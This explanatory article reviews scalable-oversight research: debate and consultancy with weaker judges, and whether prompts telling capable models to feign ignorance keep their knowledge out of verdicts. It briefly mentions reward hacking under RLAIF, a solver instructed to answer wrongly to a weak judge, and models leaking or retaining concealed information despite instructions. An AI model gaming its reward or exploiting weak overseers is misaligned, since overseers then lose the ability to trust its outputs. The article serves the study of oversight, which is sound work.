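# Telling a capable language model to act ignorant when it judges oversight experiments

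## Why oversight experiments need a judge who knows less

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than the people or weaker models supervising them. It is needed because of how developers train language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that people rate highly. The method depends on raters being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that where raters cannot do this, training may only teach a model to sound truthful.

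Researchers study this problem in small experiments. They give a question to strong models, have the models argue about the answer in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and count how often the judge ends up right. Strong language models are cheaper and faster judges than humans, but they often already know the answer, so some researchers tell them to act as if they don't. The value of such an experiment then depends on whether the instruction keeps the judge's knowledge out of its verdicts.

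### Debate and consultancy

The experimenter takes a question with a known right answer and pairs that answer with a wrong one. In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers over several rounds, and a judge reads the transcript and picks one. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, so an opponent who knows the subject will expose a lie the judge would have missed. In *consultancy*, a single model argues for an answer the experimenter assigned, which is right half the time, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a single expert may be lying and nobody contradicts it. Ordinary chatbot use is similar, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, since a user usually has one model's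 answer and must decide whether to accept it.

Experiments on both debate and consultancy measure *judge accuracy*, the share of questions on which the judge's verdict is correct. Experimenters mostly care about *protocol effects*, which are differences in accuracy between debate and consultancy, or between either of them and a judge who gets no help.

Oversight experiments presuppose that the judge needs the arguments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) explain that a judge with the same knowledge as the debaters can ignore the transcript and rely on its own expertise. They had copies of GPT-4 debate in front of another GPT-4 on ten public question sets. On nine of the ten, the judge did worse after a debate than the same model did by answering directly.

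### Hiding the text

The early experiments kept the judge less informed by withholding a document. Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test whose harder questions most people get wrong after 45 seconds with the text. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, read the story, while the judges saw only the arguments and short excerpts the debaters chose to reveal. General knowledge was of almost no use because the stories are fiction. Before any argument, judges put their confidence between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, so they were guessing at the start. Their final accuracy was 84% with debate and 74% with consultancy.

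Khan and colleagues kept the hidden stories, replaced the human debaters with models, and used both people and models as judges. Each story ran to about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly, because a judge without the story has no other protection against made-up quotations. They also set two reference points. A *naive judge* sees only the question and the two answers, which gives a floor and shows whether the judging model picked up the answers in training. An *expert judge* reads the whole story, which gives a ceiling.

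| What the judge sees | Model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only (naive) | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story (expert) | 92.5% | 89% |

The human figure in the last row comes from the people who originally validated QuALITY, since Khan and colleagues did not run that condition themselves. The figure that matters most for what follows is the 48%. With two answers to choose from, it is a coin toss, so whatever the model had stored about these stories, it could not get to the answer from the question alone. To say how much of the distance between floor and ceiling a protocol covers, they borrowed a ratio from earlier work:

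performance gap recovered = (protocol accuracy − naive accuracy) / (expert accuracy − naive accuracy)

Debate recovered about 60% of the gap. The gap is the room a protocol has to improve on the naive judge, and it shrinks as that judge gets more questions right.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, then used nine test sets to check whether the result held beyond one set of stories. Three had an article to hide from the judge: QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of the science test GPQA in which an expert's explanation served as the article. Five had no article: MMLU (school and college subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), PrOntoQA (formal logic), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and GPQA itself. The ninth, MMMU, added images. As a lower bound, they used a *direct question-answering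 baseline*, in which the judge model answers by itself, without the article. For the three sets with articles, they also ran a version of this baseline in which the judge could read the article.

Debate helped more when the debaters had information the judge lacked. When the article was hidden from the judges, debate lifted all of them above the floor except the weakest, a small model called Gemma 7B, though none did as well with debate as by reading the article. On the five text sets where no information was hidden, most of the benefit disappeared. GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant gain, and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was also the debater, did worse with a debate than on its own.

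### Where an ignorant judge can come from

People are the obvious choice for a judge who knows less, and probably still the best one, but they are expensive. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 annotators, kept 21 after training and a trial period, and paid them $35 an hour for more than a thousand hours of judging, or at least $35,000 in wages. People also remember what they have read, so an annotator who has judged one question about a story can't be used for any other question about it. This left only 200 usable questions for all the human experiments. Kenton and colleagues used models throughout and made roughly five million model calls.

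A weaker model is the cheap replacement, but it reasons worse as well as knowing less. Khan and colleagues had Claude 2 judge debates between GPT-4 debaters on ordinary knowledge questions and saw no improvement. They suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments to make use of them. Later work with much stronger models points the same way. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles, where the judge could see the puzzle and a proposed answer. In three pairs, debate beat a form of consultancy in which the model defends its own answer, by 14 to 16 points on a score that weighs verdicts on right and wrong answers equally. Debate made almost no difference in the other two pairs, whose judges were the small models Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20B.

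In one of their transcripts, a critic correctly told a small judge that a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks, credited the program with a special case for zero that the code did not contain, and rejected the objection with high confidence. It had the information it needed, so the mistake did not come from a lack of knowledge.

There is also a limit to how strong a system a weak judge can oversee. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises 2025 work across four games, which found that debate was the most successful protocol at a fixed gap in strength, but that every protocol succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

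Hiding a text from the judge creates a knowledge gap without requiring a weaker reasoner, which is one reason Khan and colleagues prefer this method. But it only works for questions whose answers are in a document the judge hasn't already learned. Kenton and colleagues object that a superhuman system will differ from its supervisors in mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, as well as in access to a document. An experimenter who wants to learn whether debate helps a layperson judge a medical or chemical question can't create the gap by hiding an article, because the judge model learned the subject in training.

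Stronger models have made this worse. By early 2024, GPT-4 could correctly answer more than 70% of the questions without help in each of the public sets that Khan and colleagues first tried. They then turned to GPQA, a set of questions that specialists wrote to be hard to look up. GPT-4 scored below 40% on it, so a GPT-4 judge lacked the answers, but the GPT-4 debaters lacked them too and could not build a persuasive case. When the same strong model fills every role, questions tend to be either too easy for the judge or too hard for the debaters.

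More recent judges leave even less room for improvement. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the weaker judges were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each answered about 85% of the questions correctly before reading any debate, so no protocol could raise their accuracy by more than about 15 points. After debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 79%, though that drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

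### Not having read, and pretending not to have read

The remaining option is to instruct a capable model to be ignorant. The experimenter might tell the model that it is a layperson with no training in chemistry, tell it to set aside anything it knows about the topic, or assign it a mistaken belief, as some recent debate experiments do. If the instruction worked, the experimenter could get a judge with the reasoning of a strong model and the knowledge of a novice, on any subject, by adding a sentence to the prompt.

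Telling a capable model to act ignorant differs from what the 2024 experiments did, although their prompts also mention what the judge does not know. On the sets with a hidden article, Kenton and colleagues told their judges, "you haven't read the article, making your task challenging". They adapted the prompt from Khan and colleagues, and the changes they list are small, such as "article" in place of "story". The sentence about the article was true, because the article was not in the judge's input and the judge had no way to consult it. On the sets with nothing hidden, Kenton and colleagues dropped the sentence, and the prompt there does not claim that the judge is ignorant of anything.

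A judge that was never shown the story is in a state of *true ignorance*, because it does not have the knowledge. A judge told to ignore the chemistry it learned in training is in a state of *simulated ignorance*. It still has the knowledge, stored in the same numerical weights that compute its verdict, but it is told to act as if it did not. If that instruction were deleted from the prompt, the second judge could use its chemistry again, while the first would still not know the story.

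A model judge may already know an article that the experimenter withholds from it. Michael and colleagues noted that the QuALITY stories are in the public domain and probably appear in GPT-4's training data, so a model judge might use prior knowledge of a story instead of relying on the debate. Kenton and colleagues suspected that a judge may well know the facts needed for BoolQ without the Wikipedia article. In both cases, the prompt correctly describes what is missing from the judge's input, but the model may still know it from training. The naive judge's 48% score on the stories is therefore better evidence of ignorance than anything in the prompt. However, a verified quotation during a debate could still help the model recall something that the question alone did not.

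A model that knows chemistry has a high naive score, meaning it often answers correctly without seeing the debate. The instruction to act ignorant is supposed to compensate for this. For that to work, the model has to try to follow the instruction, and it has to be able to work out what someone without the knowledge would conclude from these particular arguments while its own answer is already available. If it only partly succeeds, it will still return a verdict in the right format, but some of its correct verdicts will come from its own knowledge rather than the debate.

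## The instructions used, and what each one manages to suppress

Experimenters have several ways of telling a capable model not to use what it knows. They can tell it to imagine being someone else or living at an earlier date, or they can let it keep its knowledge but tell it to leave that knowledge out of its reasons. The *cutoff instruction*, which tells a model to use only what people knew before a stated date, is the easiest to test, because events have dates and an experimenter can look up what was true at the time.

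### What each instruction requires

| Instruction | For example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Play a non-expert | You are a layperson who never studied chemistry | Guess what such a person knows and how they would reason |
| Hold a stated belief | You believe that this drug is safe | Reason from the belief, along with whatever else a person who held it would think |
| Use only what was known before a date | Your memory ends on December 31, 2018 | Put a date on every relevant fact and undo the effects of the later ones |
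| Treat a named item as unknown | You have never heard of this company | Drop what it knows about the company and keep what it knows about companies in general |
| Judge only on the transcript | Do not bring in outside knowledge | Check that each reason for the verdict appears in the debate |
| Accept only certain kinds of evidence | Count only quotations that match the source text | Sort the evidence in the debate by kind |

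Instructions that specify a persona, a belief, a date or a named item all ask the model to pretend, but they differ in how much the model must decide for itself about what to treat as unknown. Many people who never studied chemistry know not to mix bleach with ammonia, so a model playing a layperson has to decide whether its character knows this. A stated belief gives the model a definite starting point, but the experimenter rarely spells out what else a person with that belief would think. Naming one item leaves related knowledge unaffected, so a model that claims never to have heard of a company may still draw on detailed knowledge of its competitors.

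Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote two cutoff instructions in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* One tells the model that its memory ends on December 31 of a given year and that it must assume it never learned anything later, however obvious it seems. The other allows silent reasoning but forbids the model to reason about any later event or trend. Although a date seems to be the clearest boundary, the model can't always tell whether a fact falls before or after it, because some of the text it learned from is undated.

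### Ruling evidence out

A rule about evidence requires less than any of these pretences. A mathematics teacher marking a proof of a theorem she knows to be true can still fail the proof if a step doesn't follow. She only has to not use the theorem's truth as a reason for her mark. If she had to pretend ignorance, she would need to work out how plausible each step would have looked to her without the theorem, and she couldn't check whether she had got that right.

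An experimenter can also check whether a judge followed a rule about evidence more easily than whether it successfully pretended to be ignorant. Checking the rule involves comparing the judge's written reasons with the transcript. Checking the pretence requires a judge who really doesn't know the answer, and forecasting is one of the few fields where such a judge is available.

A drawback of telling a judge to ignore outside knowledge is that it can still use much of what it knows. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports on 60 debates between models on policy motions, such as whether the G20 countries should join a single carbon market. The study mainly tested whether debaters overrate their chances, but a jury of six model judges also ruled on every debate. The prompt told judges to decide "solely on the arguments made within the debate text provided"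 and not to introduce outside knowledge or opinions. It also told them to prefer specific, verifiable evidence to vague claims, and to distrust any argument that infers a cause from a correlation.

A judge can't follow that prompt without outside knowledge and its own sense of what is plausible. One line requires the judge to consider whether a cited source is generally regarded as reliable, which the judge can't learn from the transcript unless the debaters argue about it. Another requires it to put every argument in its strongest form, and a third requires it to estimate how strong an unanswered argument was to begin with.

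The jury's results don't show how well the rule worked. The six judges were unanimous in only 23 of the 60 debates. The side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the time. Prasad and Nguyen could not explain this, and they left the jury's verdicts out of their main findings. A policy motion has no agreed correct answer, so nobody can tell whether a verdict followed the arguments or the judge's own opinion of carbon markets.

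Some experimenters restrict what the judge rules on instead of what it may use. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it according to the verdicts of a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge did not need to pretend, because it really was weaker. It solved about two thirds of the problems on its own, and the model in training soon overtook it. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning behind it.

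In the published sample verdicts, the judge often works on the problem itself. One problem asks for the smallest whole number whose square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root, all rounded down, differ from each other and from the number itself. The solver, under instructions to answer wrongly, tried several cases that led nowhere and then announced 1024. The solver's text contained no calculations of the roots of 1024, so the judge did them itself. It put the eighth root at 1 and concluded that 1024 met the condition, which it doesn't, because the seventh and eighth roots are both 2. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the judge still ruled against the solver because the answer did not follow from the working. Nobody had told this judge to set its mathematics aside, but the case shows how readily a judge works on a question itself when it could simply weigh the solver's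 text.

### Stated knowledge, reasoning and verdict

An instruction can change any knowledge a model states, any reasoning it writes out, and its verdict. A change in one does not guarantee a change in the others.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, published sample answers in which the knowledge a model claimed to have didn't match the knowledge it used. They gave models the cutoff instruction from Gao and colleagues, sometimes with an extra step before the answer. In one example, the model had to define "flash mob" using only what people knew before 2003, when the term had no settled dictionary meaning. The extra step was to state its limits, and the model wrote that its knowledge stopped before 2003. It then gave the modern definition, including the part about social media.

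The reverse happened when the model was told to forget everything from 2021 onwards and asked whether Bitcoin is legal tender in El Salvador. Given only the instruction, it answered yes, which was true later but not at the end of 2020. When it had to reason step by step, it wrote that the country's parliament voted for the change on June 9, 2021, a fact it was supposed to have forgotten. It then added that it had no information about events after 2020 and answered no, as the experimenter wanted.

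Reasoning may also draw on a withheld fact without mentioning it. In another attempt at "flash mob", the model planned to rely on usage before 2003, then built up the modern definition piece by piece without mentioning any later event. Prasad and Nguyen found a related mismatch among their debaters, who wrote private reasoning and then bet on their own chances of winning. When the reasoning contained a number, the bet differed from it between 9% and 20% of the time, depending on the set-up.

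Oversight experiments calculate accuracy from the judge's verdicts, so an instruction to act ignorant works only if it changes those verdicts. A judge's claim to know nothing about chemistry is little evidence of anything except that it understood the instruction.

### Cutoff instructions on direct and indirect questions

Gao and colleagues measured only the model's answers because both of their instructions forbid it to explain itself. A model that "forecasts" share prices from 2010 to 2015 may be remembering them, so they built three sets of questions to test whether a prompt could substitute for an earlier training cutoff.

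The *direct facts* set has 675 yes-or-no questions whose answers changed because of some event since 1960. For example, TikTok is not accessible in India today, but a model whose memory stops before 2020 should say that it is.

The *changed word meanings* set has 303 words, and the model has to define each one as people understood it before the cutoff. With an early enough cutoff, it should define "TikTok" as an imitation of the sound of a clock.

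The 689 questions in the *causally related facts* category each have an answer that depends on a later event the question never mentions. For example, a model with a 2018 cutoff is asked what year the Tokyo Olympics take place. It should answer 2020, since the games moved to 2021 only because of the pandemic.

GPT-4o generated most of the material, partly from over 200 Wikipedia articles about 21st-century events. Three other models then tried each item without a cutoff. Gao and colleagues discarded an item if none of the three gave the expected answer, and they checked the rest by hand.

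They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B with both instructions. On direct and causally related facts, the instruction succeeded if the model changed its usual answer. For word meanings, they converted each definition into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and measured how similar two definitions are by the cosine of the angle between their lists. They then calculated how far a definition leans towards the old meaning:

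lean = cos(definition, old meaning) / [cos(definition, old meaning) + cos(definition, new meaning)]

The instruction counted as successful if the lean was greater with it than without it. This is a generous test, since a definition that is still plainly modern passes if it moves even slightly in the right direction.

On average, the instructions succeeded on 82.5% of the direct facts, 70.0% of the word meanings and 19.2% of the causally related facts. A model guessing at random would have changed at least half of its answers, so at 19.2% the models were still relying heavily on what they knew.

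A plausible reason for the difference is what the model has to notice. When a question asks about the withheld fact itself, the model can recognise the fact as too recent and give the other answer. The Olympics question doesn't mention the fact to be set aside, the pandemic, so the model has to realise that "2021" depends on it. Gao and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the failures, though they tested neither: some training text has no dates, and developers probably don't include cutoff instructions in the examples they use to teach models to follow instructions.

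A judge in an oversight experiment is like the model with the Olympics question. The experimenter asks it which debater is right, and its knowledge of chemistry bears on the answer even though no one asks about that knowledge directly. A high score on direct questions is therefore weak evidence that the same instruction would keep the judge's knowledge out of its verdict.

Gao and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table gives success rates for each of the two instructions.

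| Model | Direct facts | Word meanings | Causally related facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% / 86.5% | 74.6% / 69.3% | 14.4% / 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6% / 76.4% | 57.8% / 57.1% | 15.2% / 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.1% / 84.6% | 66.7% / 66.7% | 72.3% / 70.1% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 89.9% / 88.7% | 56.8% / 61.7% | 47.8% / 53.3% |

Only the models that answer at once fail almost completely on causally related facts. Reasoning models do much better there, though even DeepSeek-R1 kept its usual answer more than a quarter of the time, and they are no better at forgetting what words mean. Gao and colleagues conclude that the causally related questions test causal reasoning more than recall. That seems right, but it makes the reasoning models' success less useful than it looks. To work out that the games would have taken place in 2020, a model probably has to remember the pandemic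 and then remove its effect. It can do this when one identifiable event separates the two answers. A judge's knowledge of chemistry affects its view of an argument in many places at once, and there may be no single fact to remove.

### Making the model restate or recall

Asai and colleagues tried to make the cutoff instruction more effective by having the model write one short sentence before its answer. In *self-recall*, the model restates the cutoff. In *question-recall*, it lists events or facts relevant to the question, with their years, or notes that there were none before the cutoff. They also combined the two, in both orders, and compared them with two standard ways of prompting a model to reason, including telling it to think step by step. They tested GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI.

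They reused the three question sets and added a stricter score for the causally related facts, which counts an answer only if it is correct under the cutoff, not whenever it changes. The success rates on that score were as follows.

| Model | Instruction alone | Step by step | Restating the cutoff | Recalling dated facts | Restating, then recalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 53.2% | 43.6% | 58.6% |
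| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 68.4% | 68.9% | 70.2% |

A single sentence restating the cutoff raised scores by 7 to 14 points. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's score. Asai and colleagues suspect that this reasoning leads the model to recall facts from after the cutoff, which then decide the answer. DeepSeek-R1 still did well, perhaps because a model trained to reason at length is better at noticing that a fact it has just recalled is too recent. The step-by-step prompt made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before answering anyway.

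They think restating the cutoff helps because the model has then declared it about itself, which makes it more likely to persist while the model writes its answer. They did not test this. The sentence may also just remind the model, right before it answers, which answer the experimenter wants.

The gains elsewhere were smaller. On direct facts, restating and then recalling raised Llama-3.3-70B from 68% to 80% and GPT-4o from 65% to 74%, but gpt-oss-120b fell from 81% to 79%. Scores on word meanings hardly changed, and the largest gain was GPT-4o's, from 67% to 71%.

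These figures also show how much an instruction's measured success depends on the choice of questions. Given the same instruction in both studies, GPT-4o changed its answer on 85.5% of the direct facts and 14.4% of the causally related ones in Gao and colleagues' study, a gap of 71 points. In Asai and colleagues' study, using the more lenient score that counts any change, the rates were 64.7% and 56.7%, a gap of 8 points. Asai and colleagues kept only the questions that all of their models answered correctly without an instruction, which may explain part of the difference between the studies. Direct questions were still easier for all three models, but the gap was smaller than the original averages suggest, and neither set of percentages should be carried over to a new experiment.

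Asai and colleagues built a fourth set to test whether the distance between the cutoff and the event matters. It covers 900 historical events, 100 from each century since the thirteenth. They always asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred, with the cutoff set zero to nine years before it. They used only events that Llama-3.3-70B could date correctly, so a wrong answer could not come from not knowing the event. With the instruction alone, the model correctly denied the event 67% of the time when the cutoff was in the year of the event and 75% when it was nine years earlier. Restating and then recalling, the best prompt, raised the average over all ten distances from 72% to 89.5%, so the model still failed about one time in ten on a very direct question.

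These tests also reward answers that a person without the knowledge might not give. Someone in 1780 who was asked "Has an event called the French Revolution ever occurred?" would not know of one, but might well wonder why anyone was asking. The test counts only "no" as correct. Another question asks when the YouTube Partner Program launched, with a cutoff before YouTube existed, and the correct answer is "Never launched". Someone who had never heard of YouTube would more likely infer from the question that the programme did launch, and guess a year. A model can therefore pass by using its knowledge of an event to deny it.

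A judge has the harder task of weighing arguments as someone without its knowledge would. Asai and colleagues warn that their prompts "cannot guarantee true forgetting" and advise caution when someone needs reliable control over what a model uses. An experimenter could adapt the method to a debate by having the judge write that it has no training in chemistry and then list what a layperson knows about the question. But the recall step depends on the model knowing which facts to include and which to leave out. For dates, this can be checked against the historical record, but there is no comparable record of what a layperson knows about chemistry.

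## How withheld knowledge still reaches the verdict

Cutoff tests measure how often an instruction to act ignorant fails. Tracing a question through the model to see where the instruction can have an effect helps explain the failures.

### From the question to the verdict

A language model turns each token of its prompt into a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets a token take in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The model picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. A judge writes its reasons and verdict this way.

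What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, which the prompt does not change. An instruction can only affect the activations of later tokens, which attend to it, and through those activations the final probabilities. Tokens cannot attend to later text, so if the question comes before the instruction, the model processes the question exactly as it would have without the instruction.

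A language model told to judge as a layperson still knows chemistry when it reads an argument about acids. That knowledge can affect its verdict if the model recalls a fact before the instruction influences its output, if being told to avoid chemistry keeps the subject active in the model, or if the model writes its reasoning to fit an answer it already favours.

### Recalling a fact before suppressing it

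Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, looked inside models that had learned to pretend to forget. They *fine-tuned* two small open models, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which means they changed the models' weights by training them further on new examples. The examples taught each model to reply "forgot" if the answer to a question matched a word placed between two special markers in the prompt. When asked where the Eiffel Tower is, the model should say "forgot" if the marked word is "Paris" and answer "Paris" if the marked word is "Japan".

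To see when the model made this choice, Takashiro and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer, showing the token the model would produce if it stopped there. With either word between the markers, the lens showed "Paris" while the model was still reading the end of the prompt. "Forgot" replaced it only in the final layer, just before the answer. They conclude that the models only pretend to forget.

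Their averages are less clear than this example. They also scored how consistently the correct answer was the most probable token across the layers. When they trained every layer, the score was between 0.02 and 0.06 on questions about authors, which resembled the training examples, and between 0.14 and 0.42 on general-knowledge questions. When they trained only the last layer, the score was between 0 and 0.05. That training leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so the low score probably means that the lens can miss an answer the model still has. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), a study of how models recall lists of facts, also warns that the lens may be unreliable in early layers.

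The fine-tuned models are limited evidence about prompting because their training rewarded only the final output, so it did not discourage recalling the answer earlier. Takashiro and colleagues tested an ordinary prompt without fine-tuning, but they measured only the output. The prompted model scored 0% both on the questions it should forget and on those it was free to answer, so the strict answer format was probably part of the problem.

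Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied prompting alone, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 28 layers. The experiment used 2,500 prompts that each called for one obvious word, such as the capital of France. Rana measured the probability of that word, *P*₀, and then added an instruction not to use it. In 40,000 sampled answers, the model used the forbidden word 5% of the time when *P*₀ was below 0.2 and 44% of the time when it was 0.8 or more. The fitted curve was:

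probability of using the forbidden word = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × *P*₀)

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The more strongly the model initially favoured an answer, the more often the instruction failed.

Rana then compared prompts where the instruction worked with prompts where it failed, all with *P*₀ of at least 0.8. Without the instruction, the two groups looked the same, and the forbidden word ended at a probability of 0.93 or 0.94. With the instruction, the probability fell to 0.22 where the model complied but only to 0.86 where it did not. The groups diverged in layers 22 to 27.

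To test whether these layers mattered, Rana copied activations from a run without the instruction into a run with it, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. Copying from layers 0 to 17 changed nothing. Copying from the last two layers raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24 to 0.38 on prompts where the model had complied, which undid much of the instruction's effect.

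These results support the idea that the instruction acts late, but they complicate the claim that recall comes first. The forbidden word also became visible to the logit lens only in layers 22 to 27, so recall and suppression may compete in the same few layers. A ban on a word is also easier to follow than a ban on knowledge, since a model can avoid "Paris" while still using everything it knows about the city. The evidence comes from one researcher's experiments on one small model. The researcher corrected several errors in the first version and reran every experiment.

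*Overthinking the Truth* (2023) found a similar pattern when prompts contained wrong worked examples. Models copied the errors, and their final layers made the answers less accurate than answers read from the middle layers.

A debate judge also doesn't need to produce the answer, only to choose between the two in the prompt. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues similarly define a model's knowledge as how often it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. They trained a simple classifier to rank answers using the activations of three open models, and compared it with the best ranking they could get from the models' output probabilities. By this measure, the activations contained 40% more knowledge on average, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it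 once in 1,000 attempts.

Nobody had asked these models to feign ignorance, and extracting the extra knowledge required a trained classifier, so it's unclear how much of it would affect a verdict. Still, a judge that fails to state a fact may recognise it when a debater states it.

### Avoiding a subject keeps it active

A model told not to mention knives has to process the word "knives" to follow the instruction. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) tested whether the forbidden concept stays active afterwards. The title refers to a 1987 psychology experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear had trouble avoiding the thought.

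The experiment used 17 concepts and 136 everyday writing prompts, such as a request to describe an arctic environment. Each prompt appeared in several versions: alone, with an instruction to mention the concept, and with an instruction not to mention it. In another version, the instruction described the concept without naming it, and in a control version it banned something unrelated. The experiment then used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to estimate from the model's activations whether a concept is present.

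When Llama-3.1-8B had to avoid a concept, the probe's score for it, on a scale from 0 to 1, was much higher than when the prompt never mentioned it. The difference was up to 0.63 when the probe read an average over all the tokens, and up to 0.81 when it read only the tokens tied to the concept. When the instruction only described the concept, the difference was up to 0.53. The model had just read about the concept in the instruction, which makes the higher scores less surprising. Scores were generally highest when the model was told to mention the concept.

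The effect on the model's writing was small. Both kinds of ban eliminated the forbidden words, but the text was still closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than text from the plain prompts, by 0.012 on a similarity score. When told to avoid the topic of self-harm, the model often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care. Ramnauth and Scassellati stress that their evidence is correlational, so it does not show that the lingering activity caused these choices.

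Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that a forbidden concept rebounded right after the instruction to avoid it. The rebound was stronger when the text that followed was longer or related in meaning. A debate transcript is long and related to the subject the judge is told to ignore, so the rebound may be especially strong when a model judges a debate.

But an active concept does not have to affect the output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told Claude models to copy out a sentence without thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Most of the models still represented the word more strongly than baseline. In the Claude 3 models, the representation lasted into the final layer, but in newer models such as Opus 4.1 it had faded by then.

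Writing a story gives a model many choices that copying a sentence does not. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave a model a secret word and asked it to write a short story. A second copy of the model then read two stories and tried to pick the one written with a particular secret, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. No story contained its secret word. The table shows how often the reader picked correctly under three different instructions to the writer.

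| Writer and reader | No secrecy instruction | Told not to reveal or hint at the word | Told to avoid anything associated with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97–100% | 79% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97–100% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97–100% | 71% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 78% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 42% | 9% |

Telling the models not to reveal the word reduced leakage in four of the five and did nothing for Opus 4.6. When the secret was "violin", Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a slender stringed instrument and a bow. Telling a model to focus on a decoy word worked better for some models. With a decoy, the reader detected Llama 4's real secret 51% of the time, which is chance, but detected the decoy 71% of the time. The decoy barely helped Sonnet.

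These secrets were words in the prompt, while a judge's knowledge of chemistry comes from training. Leakage also depended on how much freedom the writer had. Short jokes leaked nothing, partly because Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. A one-word verdict leaves no room for imagery, so this kind of leakage probably matters more for a judge's written reasons, which shape the verdict that follows.

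### Knowing the limit and crossing it

A judge playing a novice has to keep its extra knowledge out of its decisions as well as its words. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests this in 480 scenes where a model speaks for a fictional character. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The prompt includes their words and a record showing that the character doesn't speak Spanish. A companion asks the character what the mechanics said, which the character should not know.

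A model could also name the right place by luck, so Zhang gave each scene a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. The score subtracts lucky guesses:

net use = share of replies naming the scene's own fact − share naming the twin's fact

Zhang tested eleven open-weight models with up to 40 billion parameters each. Their net use was 67 points when the character could not understand the speech and 72 points when the character could not hear it. When asked outside the role-play whether the character had understood, ten of the eleven models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. Net use was still 68 points when counting only the scenes where a model got this right, so misreading the record was not the cause.

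In a follow-up, four of the models had to choose which of two places the character would search. When Zhang changed the hidden fact to point to one of them, the models chose that place 49 to 63 points more often. This task resembles a debate verdict more closely than dialogue does, because the model must choose between two options, one of which is favoured by knowledge it should not use.

The proprietary models did much better. The table shows each model's net use when the companion asks what was said, and how often it repeated speech that the character *could* understand.

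| Model | Speech in an unknown language | Speech out of earshot | Use of permitted speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven open-weight models (average) | 82 | 87 | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (large, open-weight) | 71 | 78 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26 | 8 | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 9 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 99% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

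This is the strongest evidence that a capable model can follow such an instruction. The models almost always repeated what their characters were allowed to know, so they did not succeed by having the characters claim to know nothing. Even Sonnet 5.5, the weakest of the six, fell from 26 to 3 points when Zhang had it reason for longer. At least some language models can therefore keep knowledge out of a role.

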